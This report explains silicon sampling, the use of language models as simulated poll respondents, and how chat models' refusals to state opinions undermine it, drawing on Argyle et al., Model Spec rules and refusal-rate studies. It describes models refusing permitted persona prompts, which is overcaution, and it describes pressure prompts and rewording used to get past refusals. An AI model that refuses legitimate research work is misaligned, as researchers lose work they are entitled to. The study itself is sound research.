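# How models' refusal to state personal opinions limits their use for simulating public opinion

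## How language models are used to simulate public opinion

Silicon sampling is the use of a language model's answers in place of, or alongside, those of human survey respondents. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question and records the reply. Repeating this with hundreds or thousands of other descriptions produces something like a poll. The method requires the model to answer with an opinion, but developers train many chat models to avoid stating personal opinions.

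Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, encountered a refusal to state opinions when they put questions from opinion polls directly to OpenAI's GPT-4, listing the answer options and asking for the best one. When asked whether the United States would become more or less important in the world, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 picked less important, while the June version responded, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

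In a persona prompt, researchers describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses prompts that tell GPT-4 it is a US citizen with voting rights responding to a survey in 2020, with details such as sex, race, education and religion. The description is followed by a question taken almost word for word from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. For one question, the model has to choose which of several opinions on abortion is closest to the respondent's own and reply with only its number.

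The reply may be that number, a refusal, or a neutral answer, such as a middle option or a paragraph that sets out both sides. In *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), respondents simulated with the older GPT-3.5 clustered on a single option for six of ten topics, and "makes no difference" was one of those options. A neutral answer is counted as an opinion, possibly one the real person would never have given, while a refusal leaves nothing to count.

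### Who uses simulated respondents

Cost is the usual reason for trying the method. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a four-week survey costs $20,000 and proposes testing new questions on simulated respondents before asking real people. Pollsters also face low response rates. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Verasight, itself a survey company, says Gallup has begun research on simulated respondents. YouGov (2026) promotes its own "digital twins", simulations of particular real people, to businesses.

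In market research, Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated shoppers against 57 consumer surveys with 9,300 human respondents. The method reached roughly 90% of the reliability of human answers, but *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the test compared the simulations with people's survey answers, not their later purchases. Political campaigns are also interested. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team drew up rules for when a party may rely on a simulated focus group. The rules allow a party to use one for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

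*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for simulation with language models, but recommends it for now only for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false one. Pew Research Center is more cautious. Its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, explains in the center's *Q&A* on AI and polling that Pew reports only what real people tell it and runs simulations only as experiments. Smith reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that the latest of these experiments found that synthetic surveys do a poor job of estimating the public mood.

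### The steps of silicon sampling

Lisa Argyle and five colleagues gave the method its name in their 2023 article *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and they started from a real survey for a reason that a little notation makes clear. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The share of people who vote a given way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

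where the sum runs over all backgrounds. A language model picks up both parts from its training text: how people of a given background tend to vote, P(V | B), and a mix of backgrounds, P(B). The second part is wrong for a pollster's purposes, because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate. So Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from ANES respondents and left only P(V | B) to the model. The correction works if the model has P(V | B) about right. It also needs an answer from every background in the sample.

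Researchers then turn each respondent's traits into a persona prompt. Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories. Other researchers address the model as "you" or name only a group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, for example, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked for an answer from a group of Democrats. For more detailed prompts, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people in 2024 and put each transcript into a prompt. Anthis and colleagues favour such detail because a demographic label alone can lead the model to produce a stereotype, or to draw on text about a group instead of text by its members.

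Researchers then ask the model a question, usually a multiple-choice item from an existing poll. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) explains that existing polls are useful because survey designers have already chosen topics that matter and written answers that are easy to tally, and because the polls include human results for comparison. Chen and colleagues used OpinionQA, the dataset from that work.

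The researcher can have the model write a reply for each persona, or can record the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word. In both methods, the model answers as one respondent at a time and the researcher adds up the results, which is called emulation. The alternative, called estimation, is to ask the model directly what share of a group would give each answer. Finally, the researcher compares the simulated shares with those from human respondents.

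### What Argyle and colleagues found with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues' central concept is algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in different human groups. They argued that GPT-3 contained many slants rather than the single one usually attributed to a model, each close to that of some part of the population, and that a suitable backstory could select among them. They asked for four kinds of evidence of fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and should be able to infer the backstory from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the backstory, and the links between traits and opinions should match those in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these and looked for repeated support across datasets.

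In the first of three studies, GPT-3 produced four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, once for each participant in an earlier human survey. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge the lists. They thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The GPT-3 part of the study cost $29.

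The second study is the closest to polling. It gave GPT-3 backstories built from up to ten ANES items, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and had it complete a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". In 2012, Mitt Romney's simulated vote share was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. Donald Trump's simulated share was 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. All of GPT-3's training text predates the 2020 election. Across individual backstories, the correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or higher in all three years. The match was poor for pure independents, whose votes political scientists also find hard to predict.

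The third study gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven ANES questions and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by an average of 0.026 between GPT-3's predictions and the human answers.

These results are strong, but they concern groups in US politics, where party and ideology already predict much of the answer. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that the model could reproduce a particular individual. They also encountered a kind of missing data in the word-list study, where GPT-3 occasionally produced a short essay or nothing.

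### Measuring the match

Correlations suit a study of voting, but researchers often use total variation distance for survey answers in general, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares. The distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) uses it to compare eleven models and reports that its main population-level trends also hold under three other measures.

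In a hypothetical example, two models simulate the result of a poll that offers three answers. To average the answers, agreement counts as +1, the middle answer as 0 and disagreement as −1.

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Average | Distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | |
| Model A | 50% | 20% | 30% | +0.2 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0.60 |

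For model A the differences are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.10, so ten in every hundred simulated respondents would have to switch answers to match the human result. Model B's average is exactly right, but its distribution of answers is six times as far from the human one, because it shows an indifferent public where the real public is divided. A model that hedges on contested questions would produce this pattern, and comparing only the averages would not reveal the error.

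*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real data when it compared ten models with a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. Some models came fairly close to the average number of packs people would buy under each promotion. But when the full distribution of quantities was compared, even the best model was more than twice as far from the human answers as a crude baseline that ignored the promotions and repeated the pooled human distribution every time. The study didn't measure political opinion, but a model can also match the average answer in an opinion survey without matching how the answers are distributed.

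A perfect overall distribution can also hide errors within groups. Suppose half the humans in the table are Democrats, who split 70/20/10, and half are Republicans, who split 10/20/70. A model that gives 40/20/40 for both parties has an overall distance of 0 but is wrong by 0.30 within each party. A model that gives 80/20/0 for Democrats and 0/20/80 for Republicans also has an overall distance of 0, but it omits the 10% of each party who give the other party's most common answer. This second error is familiar from the studies that Pew Research Center summarises, which found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

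Whether a distance is small depends on the questions and the number of draws. In tests by Meister and colleagues, a guess that gave every option an equal share was off by 0.363 on average, while the best model was off by 0.226 when it stated the shares directly. Thirty random draws from the true human distribution were still off by 0.115, so part of any measured distance may be sampling noise.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores models on how closely their predictions match human answers from 20 datasets. Predicting that equal shares of people chose each answer scores 0, a perfect match scores 100, and anything less accurate than the equal-shares prediction scores below 0. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On questions chosen because groups disagree about them, scores fell when models had to simulate one group instead of everyone. The drop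 was about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and about 1 point for men or women.

### From GPT-3 to chat models

The version of GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "In 2016, I voted for", the likely continuations are candidates' names, and the backstory changes how probable each name is. Neither the training nor the prompt gives the model the role of an assistant with a policy on opinions.

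A post-trained model, which some papers call "aligned", is a base model trained further to follow instructions, help users and decline some requests. GPT-4 reached the public in this form, and it responds to a survey question as it would to a user's request. Hu and colleagues measured how post-training affects simulation in 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. It raised the score by as much as 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The gain shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions post-training lowered the score.

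They attribute this to what each stage of training penalises. The first stage minimises D(p‖q), where p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. This heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to something people write, so minority views keep some probability. Training on human ratings of replies minimises the reverse, D(q‖σ), where σ is a distribution that favours highly rated replies. This penalises the model for producing replies that are unlikely under σ, but very little for leaving out some of the likely ones, so it can settle on one well-rated answer.

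The best base model in SimBench scored only 15.9, which weakens the case for going back to base models. The comparison with post-trained models is imperfect, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from word probabilities but asked the post-trained models to state the share of people giving each answer. Stating those shares doesn't require a model to give its own opinion, so the scores are weak evidence about refusals.

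Chen and colleagues put the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA directly to GPT-4, which answered 97.6% of them in March 2023 and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5, also a chat model, answered almost all of them in both months, so post-training does not by itself produce refusals on this scale. The test used no personas, so its figures cannot be applied to silicon samples that do. But anyone putting these poll questions directly to GPT-4 would have stopped getting answers to most of them within three months, even though the product's name had not changed.

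Researchers can often reword a prompt until the model stops refusing. Anthis and colleagues warn that this can confound the variables under study. For example, if a Democratic persona answers the original prompt but a Republican persona answers only a reworded one, a difference between their answers could come from the wording rather than the party.

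## Why developers train models not to state personal opinions

In June 2023, GPT-4 told Chen and colleagues that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. This was already a stock reply. When researchers had earlier asked ChatGPT to place itself on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people's economic and social views, it answered that it did "not have personal beliefs or political opinions" and that, not being a person, it had no position on the compass. It also described itself as neutral and impartial.

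Replies in which a model says it has no personal opinions mix a claim about what the model is with a claim about how it writes, since a program may have no beliefs and still produce text that leans one way. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* mentions a British study that found a liberal slant in ChatGPT's answers, particularly on immigration, climate change and same-sex marriage. OpenAI responded that any such biases are "bugs, not features". ChatGPT's disclaimer shows how it had learned to talk about itself, which is weak evidence about what opinions it can produce when asked in another way.

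### OpenAI's rules on opinions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The first version appeared in May 2024, almost a year after the GPT-4 version that refused most of Chen and colleagues' questions, so those refusals can't have come from training on the Spec. OpenAI has revised it often since then. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

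The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as a default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like, according to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 text, which has detailed examples about opinions, is therefore still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI thinks about them.

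In that text, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override the top-level rules, which mostly concern serious harm. The objectivity rule is much lower, at "user" level, so a user or a developer can switch it off with an explicit instruction. A developer here is anyone who builds on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, which is how most researchers run silicon samples. Guidelines are lower still, and context alone can override them, as when a request to talk like a pirate is enough to permit swearing.

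The default varies with the question. The model should answer factual questions from the evidence and can chat freely about matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should still state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a user asks for role-play, the model should comply without imposing an objective point of view.

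One of OpenAI's examples is very close to the problem of silicon sampling. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", one approved reply is that the model has no opinions on that but can present varying perspectives. In a second version, a developer has first told the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. The approved reply is then a plain no, followed by reasons. In this version, OpenAI marks the first reply, word for word, as a violation.

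In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and answer yes. That works as a joke in a chat, but a researcher who uses forced choice without a persona could get the same kind of answer to a poll question and record the coin flip as an opinion.

OpenAI has also moved away from blanket avoidance of politics. When it revised the Spec in February 2025, it presented the change as an embrace of intellectual freedom and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions. By October 2025, it described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, because refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. It also tells models to avoid older phrasing such as "as a large language model". When a request conflicts with a prohibition, models from GPT-5 onwards usually explain briefly what they can't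 provide and then help as far as they can. A researcher who counts refusals by searching for "as an AI" could easily miss these replies.

### Anthropic's professional reticence

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets a norm of professional reticence for its Claude models about their own opinions on hot-button issues. This differs from OpenAI's sample reply, in which the model denies having any political views, because a doctor who doesn't discuss politics with patients may well have political views.

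The two documents also have different readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people, so that they can understand and debate the intended behaviour. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for the model. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Anthropic explains that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

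For silicon sampling, the difference between a model denying that it has opinions and declining to share them matters less than it might seem. Both concern views the model would present as its own, whereas researchers use persona prompts to request someone else's views.

### Reasons for the reticence

OpenAI's main argument concerns influence. Its models interact with hundreds of millions of people, and it regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy. A newspaper columnist who favours higher taxes reaches people who choose to read her and know her views, whereas a chat model with the same leaning would pass it on in private conversations with people of every political persuasion, many of whom had asked about something else. OpenAI summarises an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The October 2026 version of its Model Spec keeps this concern under the heading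 of human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Another reason is honesty about what a model is, though this doesn't settle what the model should say. If a model has no convictions, saying "I believe in affirmative action" misleads the user. But saying "I don't have any opinions" can also mislead if the model's answers lean consistently in one direction. OpenAI also approves a second reply to the affirmative action question, in which the model says it believes the topic is complex and then gives the case on each side.

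A more practical reason is trust. OpenAI calls truthfulness and objectivity "anchors for trust and predictability", so it requires an explicit instruction to change them, which keeps any shift in stance visible. OpenAI also wants to protect itself, and one of the three goals in its October 2025 Spec is to maintain its "license to operate" by guarding against legal and reputational harm. A model pressed to pick a side should remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view.

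Some of the pressure to keep models neutral comes from governments. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that told US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order made an exception for ideological judgments that a user prompts the model to give. Developers that want federal contracts therefore have a commercial reason to keep their models' default answers neutral, but the order gives them no obvious reason to make models refuse when a user asks them to answer as a particular persona.

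Neutrality also has moral drawbacks. OpenAI concedes that its neutrality principle may be controversial because it can leave a model neutral on things that some people find wrong or offensive. A developer that adopts the principle still has to take positions, because it must decide which questions are contested and which, such as whether slavery is wrong, have an answer that the model should state.

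### How the companies measure political bias

OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, published in October 2025, counts it as a fault when a model presents a political opinion as its own, but also when it declines to engage with a political question without a good reason. The evaluation uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and others with a strong political slant. The other three faults are covering one side more fully than another, amplifying the user's slant, and dismissing the user's viewpoint.

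Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair take opposing political sides but ask for the same kind of help. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. The test counts refusals separately because a model that refused both prompts in every pair could otherwise look perfectly even-handed.

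Both companies' evaluations penalise refusals, and OpenAI's also penalises personal opinions. The highest-scoring replies are substantive and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. That should help with silicon sampling, where every opinion belongs to a persona. But both evaluations test the kinds of request that chat users make. A model can treat left and right alike when it writes essays and still decline to answer an abortion question as a 60-year-old Baptist, or answer it with a caricature.

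### How training produces refusals

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, describe how developers usually train models to refuse. Developers start with a base model and train it on many pairs of instructions and good responses, a process called instruction tuning. To prevent inappropriate replies, they include pairs in which the user asks something unsafe or offensive and the response is a refusal. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar prompts, but as a side effect it may also refuse harmless instructions or lecture the user about whether a topic is acceptable.

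Preference training usually comes next. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, an evaluator (usually a person) marks the best one, and further training makes similar replies more likely. Lyman and colleagues point out that this indirectly skews the model towards the evaluators' values. If evaluators tend to prefer cautious replies, this stage encourages the model to refuse, even if nobody writes a refusal for it to learn from.

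A small calculation shows how a moderate preference can become a near-universal habit. Suppose evaluators compare a reply that declines to give an opinion with one that gives it, and prefer the first 80% of the time. A standard way to turn such choices into scores is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. An 80% preference corresponds to a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then favours high-scoring replies, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of declining are multiplied by e^(1.39/β). With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 16, so a model that used to decline half the time would now do so 94% of the time. A fifth of the evaluators' choices went the other way, but only 6% of the replies do. This is the same tendency to settle on one well-rated answer that Hu and colleagues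 described, applied to refusing.

A model trained not to state its own opinions may also refuse to state a persona's, probably because its training examples don't distinguish between the two. Suppose the training data include a thousand prompts like "What do you think about abortion?", each paired with a reply that declines to answer. The model could fit these examples by learning to decline when a user asks for its own view, or by learning to decline whenever a prompt asks for an opinion on abortion. Both habits produce the same replies to all thousand prompts, and they differ only when a prompt adds something like "Answer as a 60-year-old Baptist from Georgia". Unless the training data include prompts like that with proper answers, nothing in training favors the first, narrower habit.

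OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the Spec, partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. There is some evidence of this in survey-like settings. Lyman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GPT-4's refusals on sensitive and political topics depended on demographic information in the prompt, and that a user's favourite sports team could affect whether a model refused. These details should not affect refusals if a model has learned only to withhold its own opinions.

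The spread of the no-opinions rule is probably not the only reason models refuse personas. Persona prompts usually mention race, religion or sex, and developers also train models to be careful about those topics. Lyman and colleagues quote a safety benchmark whose creators recommend caution with statements such as "Black people have the highest unemployment rate," even when they are factually correct. A model trained this way might refuse a persona because of the group named in it, even if its developer had no policy on personal opinions. Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart, since companies don't publish their training examples and the refusals may look the same.

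### Whether the policies forbid simulation

The documents suggest that developers don't intend this reticence to stop models from answering as other people. OpenAI's role-play provision covers answering as someone else, and its affirmative action example treats "I have no opinions" as an error once a developer has set a viewpoint. OpenAI also tells its models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, and one of its examples of compliance is an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Anthropic's reticence concerns Claude's own opinions. A model that refuses an ordinary persona prompt by saying it has no opinions is departing from its developer's policy, at least in OpenAI's case.

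The wording of the prompt can still matter, because only an explicit instruction overrides objectivity. The first-person backstories of Argyle and colleagues suited a base model, but a chat model may take one for a user's description of himself. If the prompt then asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, without telling the model to answer as that person, the Spec calls for a balanced reply. Under the October 2026 version, as 林 describes it, inferring the desired viewpoint from the user's background would be a mistake. Adding the instruction "Answer as this person" removes the ambiguity.

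Some of the rules that users and developers cannot override cover requests similar to simulation. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. Asking how 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain would answer a question about the government is not manipulation, but OpenAI lists a request for posts that stir up anti-government feeling among them by playing on their economic anxieties as an example of one to refuse. A campaign that used simulated young voters to find out which of their fears to play on would fall between these two cases, because the model would be answering a survey for a purpose that the rule exists to prevent.

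OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely has full information about a user's situation, intent or later use of the output. For example, an academic and a propagandist can send the same persona prompt. This is a reasonable argument for somewhat broad rules, though it applies much more strongly to requests for persuasive text than to requests to pick a numbered survey answer.

### Prejudiced and mistaken answers

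Real publics include people who are prejudiced or misinformed, so a faithful simulation has to include them too. Lyman and colleagues argue that what counts as helpful and harmless depends on the task. In ordinary conversation, a model does the least harm when it is free of bias and false information. For a social scientist studying attitudes, however, reproducing the "biased, misinformed, and prejudiced thought processes" of human groups is helpful, and training that removes them can do harm. For example, a health agency that wanted to know how many people believe a false claim about vaccines would be misled by simulated respondents who all knew the claim was false.

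Lyman and colleagues object that developers make normative choices about what a model may say without research in mind, but they don't conclude that developers should stop this training. They accept that a model that simply mimicked online text, including its hate speech and falsehoods, would be unacceptably dangerous for most uses, and they share the worry that models could spread human biases on an unprecedented scale.

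How far the two aims conflict depends a good deal on the form of the answer. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars models from producing hateful content aimed at a protected group, even when playing a persona. But a simulated respondent who opposes immigration, or who would not want a neighbour of another religion, can express that view by choosing a numbered option, without any slur or insult. A realistic open-ended interview with the same respondent might contain the language that the rule forbids, so the researcher can expect a refusal or a cleaned-up version. The same applies to a persona who admires a violent extremist group, because the Spec bars praise of such groups even with a disclaimer.

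Simulating people with mistaken beliefs causes less trouble in principle. An explicit instruction can override the default rule against lying, and a model answering as someone who thinks the Earth is flat isn't deceiving a user who asked for that. Any difficulty comes from training that rewards correct answers, because a survey researcher can use only the prompt to tell the model that a wrong answer is the one wanted.

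Stereotyping is a better argument for caution than offensiveness, because it also damages the research. Anthis and colleagues warned that a model that readily answers for any group may be repeating what other people write about that group. OpenAI's rules on accents deal with a similar problem. If a user asks the model to explain cloud computing in a Mexican accent, the accent should be realistic. It is an error under these rules to refuse, or to exaggerate the accent and mention a tortilla factory. The same standard would suit survey personas, but it is much harder to apply to them. A listener can hear that an accent is overdone, but a caricatured opinion shows up only when someone compares many simulated answers with those of real people.

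Simulated opinions can also harm people who never use the model. Simulated answers cost little and look just like real ones, so anyone who can produce them can publish an invented poll or fill in an online survey hundreds of times under different identities. Refusals hinder this only slightly, because people can reword the prompt or switch models until they get answers.

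## How often models refuse, and what changes the rate

Published refusal rates on opinion questions range from zero to almost 98%. Differences between models and tasks explain much of that range. But researchers also count different kinds of reply as refusals and divide by different totals, so two published rates can differ even when the models behaved the same way.

### How researchers count refusals

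The simplest way to count refusals is to search the replies for stock phrases. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, counted every reply that began with a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "it's impossible". They did not check the results by hand, and they expect to have missed some refusals. The method can also count answers as refusals, since their list includes "no", which may be the start of an answer.

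Personas make this harder, because a model can decline in character. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) tested personas on questions about cultural norms. In one refusal it quotes, the model replies that it can't answer and adds, "I don't know much about fancy stuff like traditions". An interviewer would probably record that answer from a real respondent as "don't know".

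Human coders can read the whole reply, but they sometimes disagree about whether it is a refusal. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), two people labeled 100 replies in which a model had not picked one of the listed answers. They disagreed about whether 10 of the replies were refusals. After discussion, they counted only 6 of the 100 as refusals.

A model can also do the coding. Lyman and colleagues had GPT-4o answer seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, and compared its coding of 450 replies with that of human coders. The humans agreed with each other at 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Adding GPT-4o as a coder lowered agreement to 0.73, so it was nearly as reliable as another person.

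The refusal rate depends more on how a refusal is defined than on who applies the definition. Of the 100 model replies that Röttger and colleagues examined, 63 argued for both sides and 22 for one side, usually alongside a statement that an AI has no personal opinions. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts a reply as a refusal if it gives no opinion or only reports what a third party, such as economists, thinks. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) also counts replies that take no position. Either rule would raise the number of refusals among Röttger and colleagues' 100 replies from 6 to at least 69.

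Some researchers report only "invalid" answers, which include formatting failures. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models prompted with personas answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On questions with numeric response options, more than 10% of their answers were invalid, which looks more like trouble with the format than reluctance to answer.

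### Per prompt, per persona and per question

Suppose a researcher asks 100 personas the same 10 questions, for a total of 1,000 prompts. Model A refuses the question about abortion for every persona and answers the other nine. Model B refuses every question for 10 of the personas and answers every question for the other 90.

| | Prompts refused | Personas with at least one refusal | Questions with at least one refusal |
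|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Both models have the same refusal rate per prompt, but the researcher loses one question with model A and ten personas with model B. Someone who compared model A's rate per persona with model B's rate per prompt would conclude that A refuses ten times as often.

When each prompt is repeated, researchers must also choose whether to measure refusals per attempt or across all attempts. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models 20 times each, without personas. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 20.8% of the time but answered 90.6% of the questions at least once. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had personas answer a survey on abortion stigma, and Llama-3.1-8B refused between 8.3% and 10.2% of the 627 personas in each of three runs. Depending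 on how much the refusals overlapped across runs, between 10.2% and 27.3% of the personas were refused at least once.

### Direct questions without a persona

Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT for its opinion on 62 statements from the Political Compass and coded the replies by hand. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 (84%) and responded directly to 5. For the other 5, it said it had no personal opinions but then offered a viewpoint. GPT-3.5 refused to give an opinion on 33 (53%) and responded directly to 24.

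In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues put the same questionnaire to ten models. They listed its four options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option, but did not tell the models to choose one. An answer was valid only if it picked a single option. Both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers to the 62 statements, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one.

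Open models varied more. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 gave valid answers to 6.5% of the statements, and the middle-sized version to 45.2%. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid answers to 75.8% and 71.0%, so even the models that answered most often gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time.

GPT-4's 100% failure rate is not strictly a refusal rate, because most of the invalid replies the coders read contained arguments. A researcher whose poll offered "neither agree nor disagree" might have recorded some of these replies as that middle answer. The same objection applies to the 84% from Narayanan and Kapoor.

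### What forced choice does to the rate and to the answers

A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, 10 of which had used such a prompt. To measure its effect, they added four instructions of increasing force. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second told it that it had to pick an option. The third added that the user would otherwise lose his job, and the fourth that his grandmother would die as well.

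Both GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and one Mistral version gave them 100% of the time under all four instructions. The Llama 2 models complied with the two plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned the job or the grandmother, so more pressure can produce more refusals.

The GPT-4 result conflicts with that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who got a direct response from both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 about 80% of the time when they forced a multiple-choice answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered only 22.1% of the questions. The three tests used different wordings, and not all of them used the same questions or model versions. GPT-4's refusal rate under multiple choice could therefore be anything from about 20% to nearly 100%.

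Forcing an answer also affects the answer. Röttger and colleagues took GPT-3.5 and the most compliant Mistral model, kept one of the forceful instructions fixed, and reworded the opening question in ten ways with nearly the same meaning. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". The rewording moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same questionnaire.

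The next prompts dropped the answer options and asked for free text, such as a blog post, but still demanded a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and never switched the other way. Mistral did the same on 23. The share of GPT-3.5's replies that took no side also rose, from 1.9% to 8.7%.

Röttger and colleagues object that pushing a model to pick a side reveals little about the model. For silicon sampling, which doesn't depend on the model's own views, the bigger problem is that the answers are unstable. If "thoughts" and "view" produce opposite answers, forced choice has replaced a missing answer with one that depends on which synonym the prompt uses. A detailed persona might make the answers more stable, but these tests didn't include one.

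### GPT-4 with a persona

No published study seems to measure how often GPT-4 refuses an ordinary opinion poll when the prompt gives it a demographic persona. The closest study is *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* by Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024). They prompted GPT-4 and six other models with "You are a" and one of 162 personas, then gave them attitude questionnaires on subjects such as altruism, traditionalism and racist beliefs. The questionnaires had 27 items in total, each in 31 wordings, which made 837 prompts per persona.

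When the persona was a political figure, GPT-4's refusal rate ranged from 22.82% for the socialist Rosa Luxemburg to 97.85% for the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. The stated reason for refusing was that GPT-4 couldn't respond as Haider "or any other real person", which would apply to Luxemburg too. These rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse in simulated polls, because the personas in those polls are usually anonymous.

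Refusal rates differ even between ordinary labels for the same group. GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse for a "black person" as for an "african-american person", and three times as likely for a "homosexual person" as for a "gay person". A researcher who picks one of these labels for a prompt template, perhaps without much thought, also affects how many answers will be missing.

Other evidence on the GPT-4 family is mixed. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* found no refusals from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and later model, when personas judged cultural norms. But *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which asked models to estimate how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris and Donald Trump rather than to emulate voters, had to leave GPT-4 out for both candidates because it gave no usable distribution of answers. Models that declined often mentioned uncertainty about the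 future or concern about influencing voters.

### Base and post-trained models on the same task

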